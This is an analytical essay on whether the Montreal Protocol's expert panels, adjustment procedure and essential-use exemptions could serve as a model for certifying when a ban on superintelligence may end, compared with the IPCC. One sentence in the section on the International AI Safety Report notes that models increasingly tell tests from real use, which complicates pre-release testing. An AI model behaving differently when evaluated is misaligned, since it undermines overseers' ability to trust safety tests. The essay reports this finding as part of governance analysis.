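# The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels and essential-use exemptions as a model for certifying AI safety

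## A ban that waits for scientific consensus, and two models for finding it

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which countries have given up almost all of the chemicals that destroy the Earth's ozone layer. Panels of experts report to the member governments, which set binding limits on the chemicals and grant exemptions for uses that society still needs. A 2025 proposal for artificial intelligence (AI) would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Such a ban needs a way to establish that scientists agree and a way to turn their agreement into permission to develop superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol offers one model. Another, often cited in proposals for international AI bodies, is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which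 reviews climate science for governments.

### What the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open

The proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. In its single operative sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would end only if a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and if the public strongly supported the step, which the Statement calls "buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The signature count on the website has since passed 71,000.

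The sentence does not specify who would determine whether a consensus exists. It could mean agreement among machine-learning researchers, AI safety specialists or national academies of science, and these groups might well give different answers. It also sets no test for "safely and controllably". The definition of superintelligence varies slightly too. The context paragraph above the Statement refers to outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Institute's press release, refers to "most" cognitive tasks, which would catch a system earlier. The text also does not specify who acts once the conditions are met, and it mentions no government, treaty or regulator. The Institute published a US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that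 it is safe and controllable, but it gave no figure for the level of support that would count as public buy-in.

Critics and supporters argued over these gaps within days, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the exchange. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, said he could not see how existing research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe", and he feared that enforcement would need a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, answered that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, compared the Statement to calls to ban child labour made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic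 aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Tegmark's defence is fair for a declaration of values but weaker for the ban's exit condition. A ban that nobody has the authority to end is permanent by default, and one that any government may end when its own scientists are satisfied restrains very little. Mowshowitz's version leaves more to decide, since someone must set the acceptable level of risk as well as judge whether a developer has met it. In Hardin's release, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Someone would still have to decide when those measures are adequate.

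*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, shows in part how the prohibition could work in practice. It would forbid training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic that training takes), a limit some existing models already exceed, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would be responsible for governing the agreement. The halt would last until the critical problems of aligning AI with human interests are solved, so somebody would again have to determine that they are.

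Most suggestions for finding consensus involve bodies that write reports. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a machine-learning conference for the role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that some researchers want a scientific panel that involves policymakers as the IPCC does, while others would continue the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that the UK government commissioned and Bengio chairs.

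### The IPCC and the Montreal Protocol

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments make the major decisions in plenary sessions, hundreds of volunteer scientists write the reports, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. According to the IPCC (2024) fact sheet *What is the IPCC?*, the authors assess published literature, use defined terms to state how certain each finding is, and note where the literature contains several views. The IPCC does no research, and a companion fact sheet adds that it runs no models and takes no measurements. Its authors may set out what different responses to climate change would imply, but they do not tell governments which to choose. The IPCC does not negotiate treaties either. A separate negotiating committee began drafting the UN climate convention in 1990,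 and according to *Policy relevance and neutrality*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, that split strengthened the IPCC's view of itself as a scientific body.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published research suggesting that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigeration, aerosol sprays and foams, could reach the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments adopted a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, in 1985, the same year British scientists confirmed a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and its first binding limits were modest. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025), industrialised countries had to freeze and then halve their production and use of five CFCs by 2000, and to freeze three halons, which are fire-extinguishing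 chemicals. Developing countries, known as Article 5 parties after the article that covers them, got ten extra years.

The parties (the states and the European Union bound by the Protocol) have since turned those cuts into complete phase-outs and added to the list of controlled substances, the chemicals whose production and consumption the Protocol limits. Membership is universal, with 198 parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* reports that 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out and that, if countries keep complying, the ozone layer will recover to its 1980 state by around 2040 for most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. Some exemptions remain in force. Pamela Chasek, who wrote the Bulletin's account, gives much of the credit to substitutes and thinks the Protocol would have failed without them.

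### Who advises and who decides

The discussion below involves three panels of experts and two meetings of governments. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* sets out the panels' remits.

| Body | Members | Main task | Part in exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific Assessment Panel | Hundreds of scientists | Assesses the state of the ozone layer and related atmospheric science | None |
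| Environmental Effects Assessment Panel | Scientists, mainly in photobiology and photochemistry | Assesses effects of ozone loss on health and the environment | None |
| Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) | About 20 experts, with specialist committees of about 20 each | Assesses substitutes, production and emissions | Reviews requests and makes recommendations |
| Open-ended Working Group | All parties | Discusses panel reports at mid-year and prepares draft decisions | Discusses requests and TEAP's advice |
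| Meeting of the Parties | All parties | Takes decisions each year | Grants or refuses |

The parties decide whether to grant exemptions, with advice from TEAP. Each request goes to the TEAP technical options committee for the sector concerned, such as medical uses or farming. The Scientific Assessment Panel has no role in these requests. TEAP's terms of reference bar it from recommending policy, but it may give technical recommendations when the parties ask for them, as they do for exemptions.

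A recent dispute over money shows how much room this leaves the parties. During the 2026 Meeting of the Parties in Kigali, allAfrica reported in *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* that TEAP estimated developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion from the Protocol's Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. The parties had this estimate but settled on $695 million, little more than half of its lower end, allAfrica reported afterwards. Of that, $335 million was money carried over.

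Neither the ozone panels nor the IPCC prescribes policy, at least on paper. In one respect governments are more involved in the IPCC's text, because their delegates approve its summaries line by line with the scientists, whereas the Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls the ozone assessments "non-negotiated". The main difference is what happens after the experts report. An ozone report goes to a working group that drafts decisions from it and then to a meeting with the power to adopt them.

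### The case for the ozone model

Writers on AI governance have said little about this. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI that would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. It lists the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel as a possible model, alongside the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, and suggests that the Commission might adopt the IPCC's aim of being relevant to policy without prescribing it. It does not present TEAP or its reviews of exemptions as a model for the Commission. It places certificates and licences under a different institution, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, and uses the regulators of civil aviation and nuclear energy as models for that. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues also doubt that the Commission would succeed, because there was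 little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to assess and governments might politicise its work.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of cooperation that worked because the science was clear, alternatives existed, and poorer countries got help with the cost. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists precedents that scholars have drawn on for international AI institutions, including the IPCC, civil aviation, particle physics and arms control, but not the ozone panels.

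The case for using the ozone machinery to end a ban on superintelligence is therefore a reconstruction. Neither Ho and colleagues nor the Statement's signatories have put it forward. It rests on five premises:

1. Lifting a ban takes a decision, and an IPCC report does not deliver one.
2. Ozone assessments feed binding decisions.
3. The parties judge exemptions case by case, and the burden is on the applicant.
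4. Those judgements have been reliable.
5. Permission to build superintelligence needs that kind of judgement.

If all five hold, negotiators who want a ban that can end should copy the ozone arrangement rather than the IPCC, at least for the scientific condition. Neither offers a way to measure public buy-in.

Climate negotiators rely on the IPCC's literature reviews, and a superintelligence treaty could set up a panel just like the IPCC and require governments to make a decision within a year of each report. But the IPCC is a model only for producing the reports, so drafters who copied it alone would still have to devise the rest of the process, including the rule that ties decisions to reports.

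The Protocol's text is good evidence that its expert assessments are linked to binding decisions. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. The parties can then tighten the limits on a controlled substance through an adjustment, which binds all of them without new ratification. Expert work that a treaty requires as an input to a scheduled binding decision can be called "linked assessment". Only the historical record can show whether the experts' findings actually influence the decisions.

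Exemptions probably appeal to people who worry about superintelligence because the applicant bears the burden of proof. A government that wants one submits a nomination, a formal request for a stated amount of a substance for a stated use, and has to show that society needs the use and that no acceptable substitute exists. If the parties do not agree, the phase-out stands. Under a similar rule for AI, superintelligence would stay banned if there were doubt or deadlock, and a developer (or a government on its behalf) would have to make the case for going ahead.

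The claim of reliability needs evidence about individual exemption decisions, not just the treaty's overall success. A phase-out of 99 per cent shows that exemptions did not undo the ban, but the parties could have allowed many small uses that nobody needed, or refused some that patients or farmers did need, without much effect on the total.

The argument's weakest premise seems to be the one that extends it from chemicals to AI. When a government requests an exemption, nobody disputes that the substance harms the ozone layer, and the parties consider whether the use is worth a limited amount of that harm. The Statement's signatories instead want scientists to agree that superintelligence will be safe. Experts could have an excellent record of judging need and substitutes but no practice in determining whether something is safe.

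## How ozone assessments lead to binding limits

No treaty, including the ozone treaty, makes an expert report binding, so the first of the five premises is easy to accept. The second premise, that ozone assessments inform binding decisions, depends on the duty to review in Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol and the power to adjust limits in Article 2, paragraph 9.

### The duty to review and the power to adjust

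Article 6 sets deadlines for both experts and governments. According to the Ozone Secretariat's primer, the parties choose the panels' composition and terms of reference, and each panel has a year to report its conclusions. Article 6 does not require the parties to change a limit after reading the reports, or to give reasons for keeping it unchanged.

If they do want to change the limit on a substance that the treaty already controls, they make an adjustment. The Protocol's text lays down the steps:

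1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to agree by consensus.
3. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 (developing) countries present and voting and a majority of the others.
4. The treaty's depositary, which keeps the official texts, notifies the parties. The new limit takes effect for all of them six months later, unless the decision sets another date.

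A party that loses the vote cannot opt out of the result, although it can leave the treaty after giving notice. The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment, but the possibility of a vote weakens the position of any single government that refuses to agree.

The double-majority rule dates from 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) also prints the original rule, which required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. Canada, the United States, Europe and Japan then accounted for about 80 per cent of world consumption, so together they could have blocked any proposal. The present rule gives developing countries as a group the same power.

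An amendment is slower than an adjustment and binds fewer states. The parties need one to add a substance to the treaty or change its other provisions, and it applies only to the countries that ratify it. The London meeting of June 1990 adopted both kinds of change. The adjustments took effect for every party in March 1991. The London Amendment, which added new chemicals and the double majority, took effect in August 1992 and had 65 ratifications by the end of July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat. An adjustment binds every party that has already accepted control of the substance, but no others, so when the parties tightened the limits on the newly added chemicals in 1992, the new limits applied only to countries that had ratified the London Amendment.

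### CFCs from 1987 to 1992

Within five years, the parties had used these provisions to replace the 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987 with a requirement that industrialised countries end CFC consumption completely by 1996.

| Decision | Limit on CFC consumption in industrialised countries, as a share of the 1986 level | End date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None |
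| London adjustment, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, November 1992 | 25% from 1994 | Zero from 1996, except for essential uses |

The 1987 negotiators also let the parties reconsider the final cut. The step from 80 to 50 per cent would apply unless a two-thirds majority, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption of these CFCs, decided otherwise in the light of the Article 6 assessments. A deadlock would have left the cut in place. The parties never used this clause, but it was the closest the original treaty came to making expert review a basis for loosening a restriction.

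Governments set up the first panels in October 1988, before the Protocol had entered into force. There were four of them, covering science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and they drew on several hundred experts. At a meeting in Nairobi in August and September 1989, the parties' working group had the task of merging the four reports and preparing proposals for adjustments or amendments, according to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989). (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which provides the treaty's secretariat.)

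UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), which combined the panels' findings, indicated that the 1987 limits were too weak. The atmosphere held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and even if every country obeyed the Protocol, that level would at least double and might triple during the next century. The Antarctic hole had appeared when chlorine stood at 1.5 to 2 parts per billion. The scientists saw a complete end to emissions of CFCs, halons and two industrial solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, as one of the few ways to return to that level. Each further year of CFC emissions at the current rate would delay that return by about five years.

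The technology panel reported that industry could cut the five CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. The economists found that cutting the first 50 per cent would have little or no net cost, but that a transition much shorter than ten years would force firms to abandon equipment early. They could not reliably quantify the benefits, but judged them much greater than the costs.

The parties met in London seven months later. The limits they chose for each group of chemicals can be compared with what the technology panel had thought feasible.

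| Chemical | Panel's view in 1989 | Limits agreed in London in 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five main CFCs | Cut of at least 95% feasible by 2000 | Cut of 100% by 2000 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Complete phase-out feasible by 2000 | Cut of 100% by 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cut of at least 90% feasible by 2000 | Cut of 70% by 2000, 100% by 2005 |
| Halons | No agreement, though most experts thought a complete phase-out by 2005 possible | Cut of 100% by 2000, except for essential uses |

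The parties departed from the panel's figures when they set legal limits. They did less than the experts thought feasible on methyl chloroform and more on halons, where some experts had considered any timetable premature. The clause on essential uses, recorded in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), made the stricter halon date less risky, because a country that found no substitute in time could ask for an exemption. The London adjustment was also lenient in one respect, since it replaced the 20 per cent cut in CFCs due in July 1993 with deeper cuts that began only in 1995.

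In London the parties committed to another review in 1992 and asked for new assessments. A year after that meeting, they also asked specifically about the implications of phasing out the chemicals earlier, for example by 1997. The chairs of the panels answered in UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991). They reported that ozone was now thinning in spring and summer as well as winter, at middle latitudes in both hemispheres. World CFC consumption was already 40 per cent below its 1986 level, and the estimated costs of a phase-out had generally fallen.

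The chairs also modelled what the parties would gain by moving faster. Under the London limits, chlorine in the stratosphere would peak at about 4.1 parts per billion around 2000. Phasing out CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and halons three years earlier would lower the peak only slightly, to about 3.9, but would cut the cumulative excess over 3 parts per billion, which the chairs used as a measure of accumulated ozone loss, by 34 per cent. They warned that ending CFC use in refrigeration and air conditioning by 1997 could cost several billion dollars more than ending it in 2000, and that any earlier date would cost disproportionately more.

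At Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties chose an earlier date anyway, agreeing to end CFC production and consumption in industrialised countries from January 1996 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting*, 1992). For halons they chose January 1994, although the halon committee's 1991 work had not explicitly considered a phase-out before 1997.

Part of the explanation lies outside the treaty. In February 1992, after NASA scientists found high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over northern latitudes, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995, which matches the Copenhagen date. Governments meeting in Helsinki in May 1989 had also declared support for a CFC phase-out by 2000, months before the first panel reports reached the working group. In both cases, the political will came from outside the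 panels. The panels gave governments an agreed account of how far the existing limits fell short and which cuts industry could manage, and the treaty set a deadline for discussing it.

### HCFCs in 2007 and the longer record

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and industry adopted them as a temporary replacement. By 2007 their use was growing fast in developing countries. That September the parties agreed an adjustment, set out in UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, that brought the main phase-out dates forward by ten years. Industrialised countries had to cut HCFCs by 75 per cent by 2010 and 90 per cent by 2015, and complete the phase-out in 2020. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010, then cut it by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025, and complete the phase-out in 2030. Both groups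 kept a small allowance for servicing existing equipment for ten more years.

At the same meeting, a TEAP task force had presented a report on HCFCs that covered trends in production and use. One of its chairs urged the early development of substitutes that have little effect on the climate. But the task force had not examined whether the available alternatives were cost-effective, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 18 September 2007* (2007). The parties addressed that gap by including in the decision an undertaking that the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay for phase-outs in developing countries, would be "stable and sufficient" to meet the agreed extra costs.

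Ozone was only part of the motive in 2007, because HCFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. Micronesia, a small island state exposed to rising seas, began the campaign for faster cuts, with support from Argentina, Brazil, the European Union and the United States. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, an article on the deal, estimates that it could prevent 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in emissions by 2040. The article attributes the agreement largely to the treaty's history of continual adjustment as science and technology advanced. That seems plausible, because the campaigners could get faster cuts without a new treaty or a round of ratifications. They only had to send out a proposal six months ahead and get the parties to adopt it at a meeting.

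The formal record is less helpful in judging the experts' influence, because the parties use the same wording whether they have followed the panels closely or gone well beyond them. In 2007, as in 1990 and 1992, they stated that they were acting on the basis of the Article 6 assessments. The 2007 wording appears in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal at the Nineteenth Meeting* (2007). The scientists claim less influence in the preface to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994), which describes the report as "part of the information" on which the parties will base future decisions.

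UNEP's *Adjustments* lists 16 decisions from nine meetings between 1990 and 2018. Thirteen date from the 1990s, and the other three from 2004, 2007 and 2018. The panels kept reporting every four years throughout. The protocol requires these reviews but doesn't require the parties to act on them, and in many cycles the parties have left the limits unchanged.

Nearly all the important adjustments have also tightened the rules. The 2018 decision was a partial exception because it let industrialised countries use their small remaining HCFC allowance for a few more purposes, such as servicing fire-protection equipment and making rocket engines. The second premise therefore holds, but with a restriction that matters for superintelligence. The Protocol provides good evidence that regular assessments can lead governments to strengthen a ban, but very little evidence of how governments would behave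 if experts told them a ban was no longer necessary.

### The Paris Agreement has no power to adjust

The ozone panels and the IPCC have similar mandates, since neither is meant to prescribe policy, so greater authority from governments does not explain why the ozone panels achieve more. TEAP's current terms of reference, adopted in 2012, also keep it from evaluating policy or judging the merit of national plans and regulations, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The panels separated advice from policy less strictly in the early years. In their 1991 synthesis, the panels' chairs wrote that "more stringent controls are justified now than in 1989", which is close to a policy recommendation. Even then, the parties decided what the controls would be.

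The climate regime differs mainly in what governments must do after receiving a report. The 2015 Paris Agreement legally requires each country to submit a new target, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years, but countries choose the level themselves and are not legally bound to achieve it. IPCC reports enter this process through the global stocktake, a collective review of progress held every five years. Under Article 14 of the agreement, the outcome shall inform countries as they update their targets "in a nationally determined manner".

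The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023, nine months after the IPCC completed its Sixth Assessment Report. Governments recognised that they were not on course to meet the agreement's temperature goals and called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. The meeting had no power to change any country's target, so no target changed as a result. At the 2018 talks in Katowice, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait objected to a text that would have "welcomed" the findings of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C, which governments had themselves invited the IPCC to write.

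Like the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement has a regular review, but it has no adjustment procedure. The older Kyoto Protocol shows that binding limits do not make up for the lack of one. It set binding emission targets for industrialised countries, but governments could extend them beyond 2012 only by adopting an amendment and waiting for ratifications. The extension covered 2013 to 2020 and did not enter into force until 31 December 2020. Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment adopted in 2012 would have bound every party the following year.

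An equivalent of Article 2(9) would let the climate meetings make binding decisions based on the same IPCC reports. Governments probably could not agree to one, since many joined the Paris Agreement because it let them set their own targets.

### Two AI assessments without a decision attached

Two international assessments of AI already exist, and both are closer to the IPCC than to the ozone system. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to support a review of the science of AI safety. It summarises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways of managing those risks, but does not make policy recommendations. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. More than 100 experts worked on the second,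 with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

That edition also suggests that scientists are far from the consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI systems, and that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The governments that receive the report meet at summits whose declarations are voluntary. In February 2025, a few weeks after the first edition, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

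The second body has a firmer legal basis. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its mandate excludes military uses and calls for an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The resolution describes this report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to the IPCC's. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

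The UN panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested groups. The resolution scheduled the first presentation for Geneva in July 2026. As in the ozone arrangement, a named body of governments has to receive the report on a fixed date. But the Dialogue exists to exchange views and cannot limit or permit AI development. No treaty authorizes any other body to do so on the basis of either report.

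This is not necessarily a failing in the two assessments, since ozone science was in a similar position before 1987. In the first half of the 1980s, researchers produced major international reviews, including one coordinated by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, but no government had a duty to act on them. Those reviews helped negotiators agree on a treaty, which then created the link between assessments and binding limits. The AI reports could likewise help negotiators agree on a superintelligence treaty, which could also name one of the reports as its source of evidence.

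### Whether linked assessment explains the Protocol's success

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the review procedure did much for the ozone layer. In this view, governments ended CFC use because doing so was cheap, and stayed in the treaty because leaving would have cost them trade or money. If so, copying the procedure for AI would copy the least important part of the treaty.

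The economist Scott Barrett gives a careful version of this argument in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), starting with the incentives of the United States. In the late 1980s, US government analysts estimated that the 1987 limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if the United States had acted alone, so it did not need much persuading.

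Barrett argues that trade restrictions kept other countries from leaving the work to the Americans. Article 4 of the Protocol banned imports of the controlled substances from countries outside the treaty, and provided for later restrictions on exports to those countries and on products containing the substances. Once enough large economies had joined, staying out meant losing both suppliers and customers. The bans also removed much of the advantage of moving a factory to a country without limits. The Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in London in 1990, covered the extra cost of complying for poorer countries. China then joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

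Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, gives science and institutions a larger role. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) he stresses that governments accepted real costs in 1987 to prevent a harm that nobody had yet measured. The 1989 UNEP synthesis supports him, describing the original limits as based on a theoretical prediction. Benedick also argues that the negotiators designed the treaty to change. They could accept modest limits because they knew that a review was coming and that they would not have to start again if the scientific findings worsened.

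The environmental policy scholar Edward Parson comes closest to defending linked assessment itself. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter of his *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), treats the expert panels as central to the treaty's ability to adapt to new knowledge. He particularly emphasizes the technology panels, in which engineers from the industries that used the chemicals worked out how to do without them. The limits gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and the panels spread news of what worked. The parties could then tighten the limits with some confidence, which gave companies a reason to keep looking.

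According to Parson's account, cheap substitutes cannot fully explain the treaty, because the treaty itself helped make the phase-out cheap. Many substitutes were not available when governments first acted. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had shelved its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as negotiations advanced. In 1989 UNEP expected the main replacement chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, with final test results at least three years away. Two years later the panels' chairs reported faster progress than anyone had predicted.

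The 40 per cent fall in consumption by 1991 is harder to interpret. The Protocol then required industrialised countries only to freeze their CFC use, so companies were well ahead of their obligations. They may have moved early because they expected the next review to bring stricter limits, which would fit Parson's argument. They may also have found that much of the change saved them money, as the economists had suggested for the first 50 per cent. Both explanations are probably true, in different industries, but the total does not show how much each contributed.

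The explanations are largely compatible because they account for different things. Trade measures and funding explain why almost every country joined and stayed. They do not explain why, within three years, the parties replaced a 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, or why they added methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride to the list. To do so, governments needed to know that the first limits would fail and that stricter ones were feasible, and they needed a quick way to adopt them. The procedure met these needs. Barrett could fairly reply that strict limits are worth little if countries leave, and that deeper cuts increase what a country can gain by staying out. The stricter limits therefore also depended on the trade measures and funding to last.

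Whaling is a rough test of this, because it had a similar procedure but lacked the incentives. The 1946 whaling convention required its commission to base catch limits on scientific findings and let it change those limits without a new treaty. But any member could exempt itself by objecting, and the whaling countries had expensive fleets to pay for. The commission kept the Antarctic limits far above what its scientists advised until the 1960s, by which time some species had collapsed.

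A superintelligence treaty with its own versions of Articles 6 and 2(9) could fail in the same way. The countries with the most advanced AI companies would have the most to gain by staying out or leaving, and no panel has told them that they could accept the first half of the restrictions without losing anything. The review procedure would give countries a sound way to decide together when to tighten or lift the ban, but they would need other reasons to be bound by the decision.

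## How an essential-use exemption is judged

Under the CFC phase-out the parties agreed at Copenhagen in 1992, the treaty's article on CFCs sets the limit at zero "save to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" production for uses they agree are essential. This wording is the starting point for the third premise, that the parties judge exemptions case by case and the burden is on the applicant. How heavy that burden is depends on the test applicants have to meet and how strictly the parties have applied it.

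### The four conditions

The Copenhagen meeting also adopted the test, and its text is in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. (The Roman numeral is the number of the meeting, in this case the fourth.) There are four conditions:

1. The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
2. No technically and economically feasible substitute is available that is acceptable for the environment and health.
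3. Users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and any emissions from it.
4. Existing stocks of stored or recycled material cannot supply enough of the substance at the right quality, bearing in mind what developing countries need.

The first two conditions determine whether a use is essential. The other two determine whether anyone may produce or import new material for it, so a use can be essential and still not qualify for an exemption. Owners of material made before a phase-out can legally keep using it without an exemption.

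The parties can refuse a government an exemption or attach further terms even if it meets all four conditions, because the decision says they should permit production "only if" the conditions hold.

The need condition excludes little by itself, since most industries can claim some connection with health, safety or the working of society. The condition on substitutes excludes more, though it disregards substitutes that are toxic or ruinously expensive. TEAP also has to consider whether regulators have approved a substitute, which matters for medicines because a manufacturer that changes a drug's formulation usually needs fresh approval. The conditions don't cover how much ozone the exempted quantity would destroy or whether the activity is safe.

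### From application to decision

Only governments can nominate a use, so a company first applies to its own government, which may turn it down. The calendar below comes from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005).

| Time of year | Step |
| --- | --- |
| September to October | The user applies to its national government |
| November to December | The government reviews the application and decides whether to nominate the use |
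| 31 January | Deadline for nominations to reach the Ozone Secretariat |
| February to April | A technical options committee reviews the nomination, and TEAP reports by 30 April |
| June or July | The Open-ended Working Group discusses TEAP's report and recommends a decision |
| September to November | The Meeting of the Parties decides |

A nomination for 2007, for example, had to arrive by 31 January 2006. One that came later was supposed to wait for the following year's meeting.

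The handbook lists 20 items of information, nine of which concern only inhalers. Every applicant must describe the use, state the quantity and quality it wants for each year, and explain why society needs that amount. It must name the substitutes it has adopted and those it investigated and rejected, with reasons. It must also describe its emission controls and its attempts to buy stored or recycled material at home and abroad. If a regulation requires the applicant to use the substance, the government must supply a copy or summary of the regulation and describe any efforts to change it. TEAP does not evaluate nominations that don't request a specific quantity.

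The Secretariat forwards each nomination to TEAP, which assigns it to one or more of its technical options committees. Members evaluate it individually and then discuss it together. They can question experts named by the nominating government, hold seminars with the applicant or visit the factory. The committees work by consensus but must reflect minority views. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's primer, TEAP passes on their final reports with any comments of its own and may correct only factual and editorial errors, with the agreement of the committee's chairs.

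TEAP then either recommends the nomination or reports that it is unable to recommend it. The wording "unable to recommend" suits the burden of proof, since TEAP does not have to show that a substitute would work for the applicant. TEAP can also decline to recommend a nomination when the government has not supplied what the parties' instructions require.

An approval permits one party to produce or import a stated quantity of a specific substance for a stated period. It does not oblige anyone to make the substance, so the user still has to find a supplier. The party has to report what it produced and used. TEAP reviews the quantity every year. Every two years, it also reviews whether the use is still essential, including whether substitutes have become feasible. Multi-year exemptions are reviewed in the same way. Decision IV/25 also instructs TEAP to consider which previously accepted uses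 should no longer qualify as essential.

### Halons

Halons came first because their phase-out took effect in January 1994, two years before that of CFCs. A notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Nominations for Exemptions to the Production and Import Phaseout* (1994), reports that the agency received more than ten applications from American users, found other ways to meet their immediate needs and nominated none. It also reports that about a dozen other governments did nominate uses, but TEAP recommended none because in each case it found either an alternative or enough stored halon for the near term.

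The parties met in Bangkok in November 1993, six weeks before the phase-out. UNEP's executive director hoped that they would accept the recommendation, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, and they did so unanimously. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/14*, they found that no new production was necessary for 1994 because feasible substitutes existed for "most applications" and because stored and recycled halon was available in sufficient quantity and quality.

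"Most applications" implies that for some applications the parties could not point to a substitute. Users of halon in those applications had to rely on stored halon, so the refusal depended on the fourth condition as well as the second. The refusal was also less harsh than a ban on using halon, because an airline or an oil platform could keep its fire-protection system and refill it with halon from someone who no longer needed theirs.

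Only France submitted a nomination for 1995. TEAP did not recommend it, and the parties repeated the previous year's finding almost word for word in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/8*. The EPA had invited American users to apply again and received no applications.

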